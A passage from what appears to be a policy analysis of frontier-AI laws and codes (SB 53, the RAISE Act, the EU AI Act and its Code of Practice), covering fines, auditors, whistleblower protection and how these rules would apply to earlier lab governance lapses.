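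| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
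| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | July 2025 | Write a framework and model reports; give the board assurance that risk management works | None of its own |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | September 2026 | Set up internal controls and a board committee; use an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which matters because the incidents of 2026 happened inside the labs. It can be fined for false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance with the framework. Because the law sets no required level of safety for models, a lab can legally weaken its framework if it does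 so openly.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring what Schuett wants. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under the code's eighth commitment, signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that their handling of systemic risk is adequate. The code suggests a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". Gomez and colleagues stress that this leaves companies free to organise the work as they choose. A lab could probably meet the commitment with a board subcommittee and some outside reviews.

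A Californian fine of $1 million would hardly affect a decision about a four-week delay, because Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The European limit is higher and depends on the previous year's turnover. For Anthropic in 2026 it is 3% of $4.59 billion, or about $138 million, which is less than one day of its third-quarter revenue. The limit will rise sharply in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 turnover. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which would cost a lab far more than the fine.

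Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify a developer's safety practices on a voluntary basis, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. The arrangement resembles the credit-rating business, since the certifiers would need customers and the developers would want the legal protection. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol in a public state register from 2027 and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The register could expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't change who pays them.

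These laws mostly spare small firms, which are usually the ones hurt by costly paperwork. Most start-ups will never reach California's revenue threshold, and the European code lets smaller companies use a simpler form of board oversight. The burden would be heaviest for a firm that has just passed the threshold and has no compliance department yet.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepted that claim, a lab's published promises would carry legal risk even where no AI law enforces them, and some labs might then promise less. California also accuses OpenAI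 of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, though OpenAI says it has cooperated.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Auditors and regulators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Schuett suggests that staff take concerns to internal audit because it is independent of management but still inside the company, so they don't have to share dangerous secrets with outsiders.

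SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and report what they learn through it to their directors every quarter. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

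The Californian protection has gaps. A product engineer who learns of a skipped review may not qualify, because only certain jobs are covered. The state's general labour law protects anyone who reports illegal conduct, but a skipped review may not be illegal. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* is broader in one respect, because it lists intentional breaches of the company's own safety policies as misconduct that staff can report. OpenAI also asks employees to speak up even when they are unsure.

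In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

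Nobody independent has established who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, and outside evaluators are not entitled to every secret. But SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to outside evaluators. Staff who think an evaluator needs to know something therefore have to rely on the lab's goodwill.

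### Which earlier failures the rules would reach

An internal audit unit would have been most useful for the disputed reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, because what directors heard did not match what people had approved. The American laws would not have covered GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. That is above the European threshold, but the EU rules govern models on the European market, so they would not obviously have covered a trial in India. SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not directly address what an executive tells his own board.

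OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute is harder to enforce by law. No law in the table requires a lab to devote a particular share of its compute to safety. Signatories to the European code are expected to give the people who manage systemic risk enough resources, including computing power, but the code sets no figure, and a long-term research team might not count as managing the risks of current models. An internal auditor could have asked the Superalignment team what 20% meant and compared the answer with the quarterly budgets, and would probably have reported within months that nobody had defined the promise. The directors could then have set a specific amount or admitted that they did not intend to.

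The late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are the easiest cases to judge under SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish its report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. A delay of 22 or 42 days would now break the law if the model passed the compute threshold, as Grok 4 very probably did, according to Epoch AI's estimate. xAI would also have needed a finished framework before the launch. Google might have relied on its "experimental" label, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a public chatbot.
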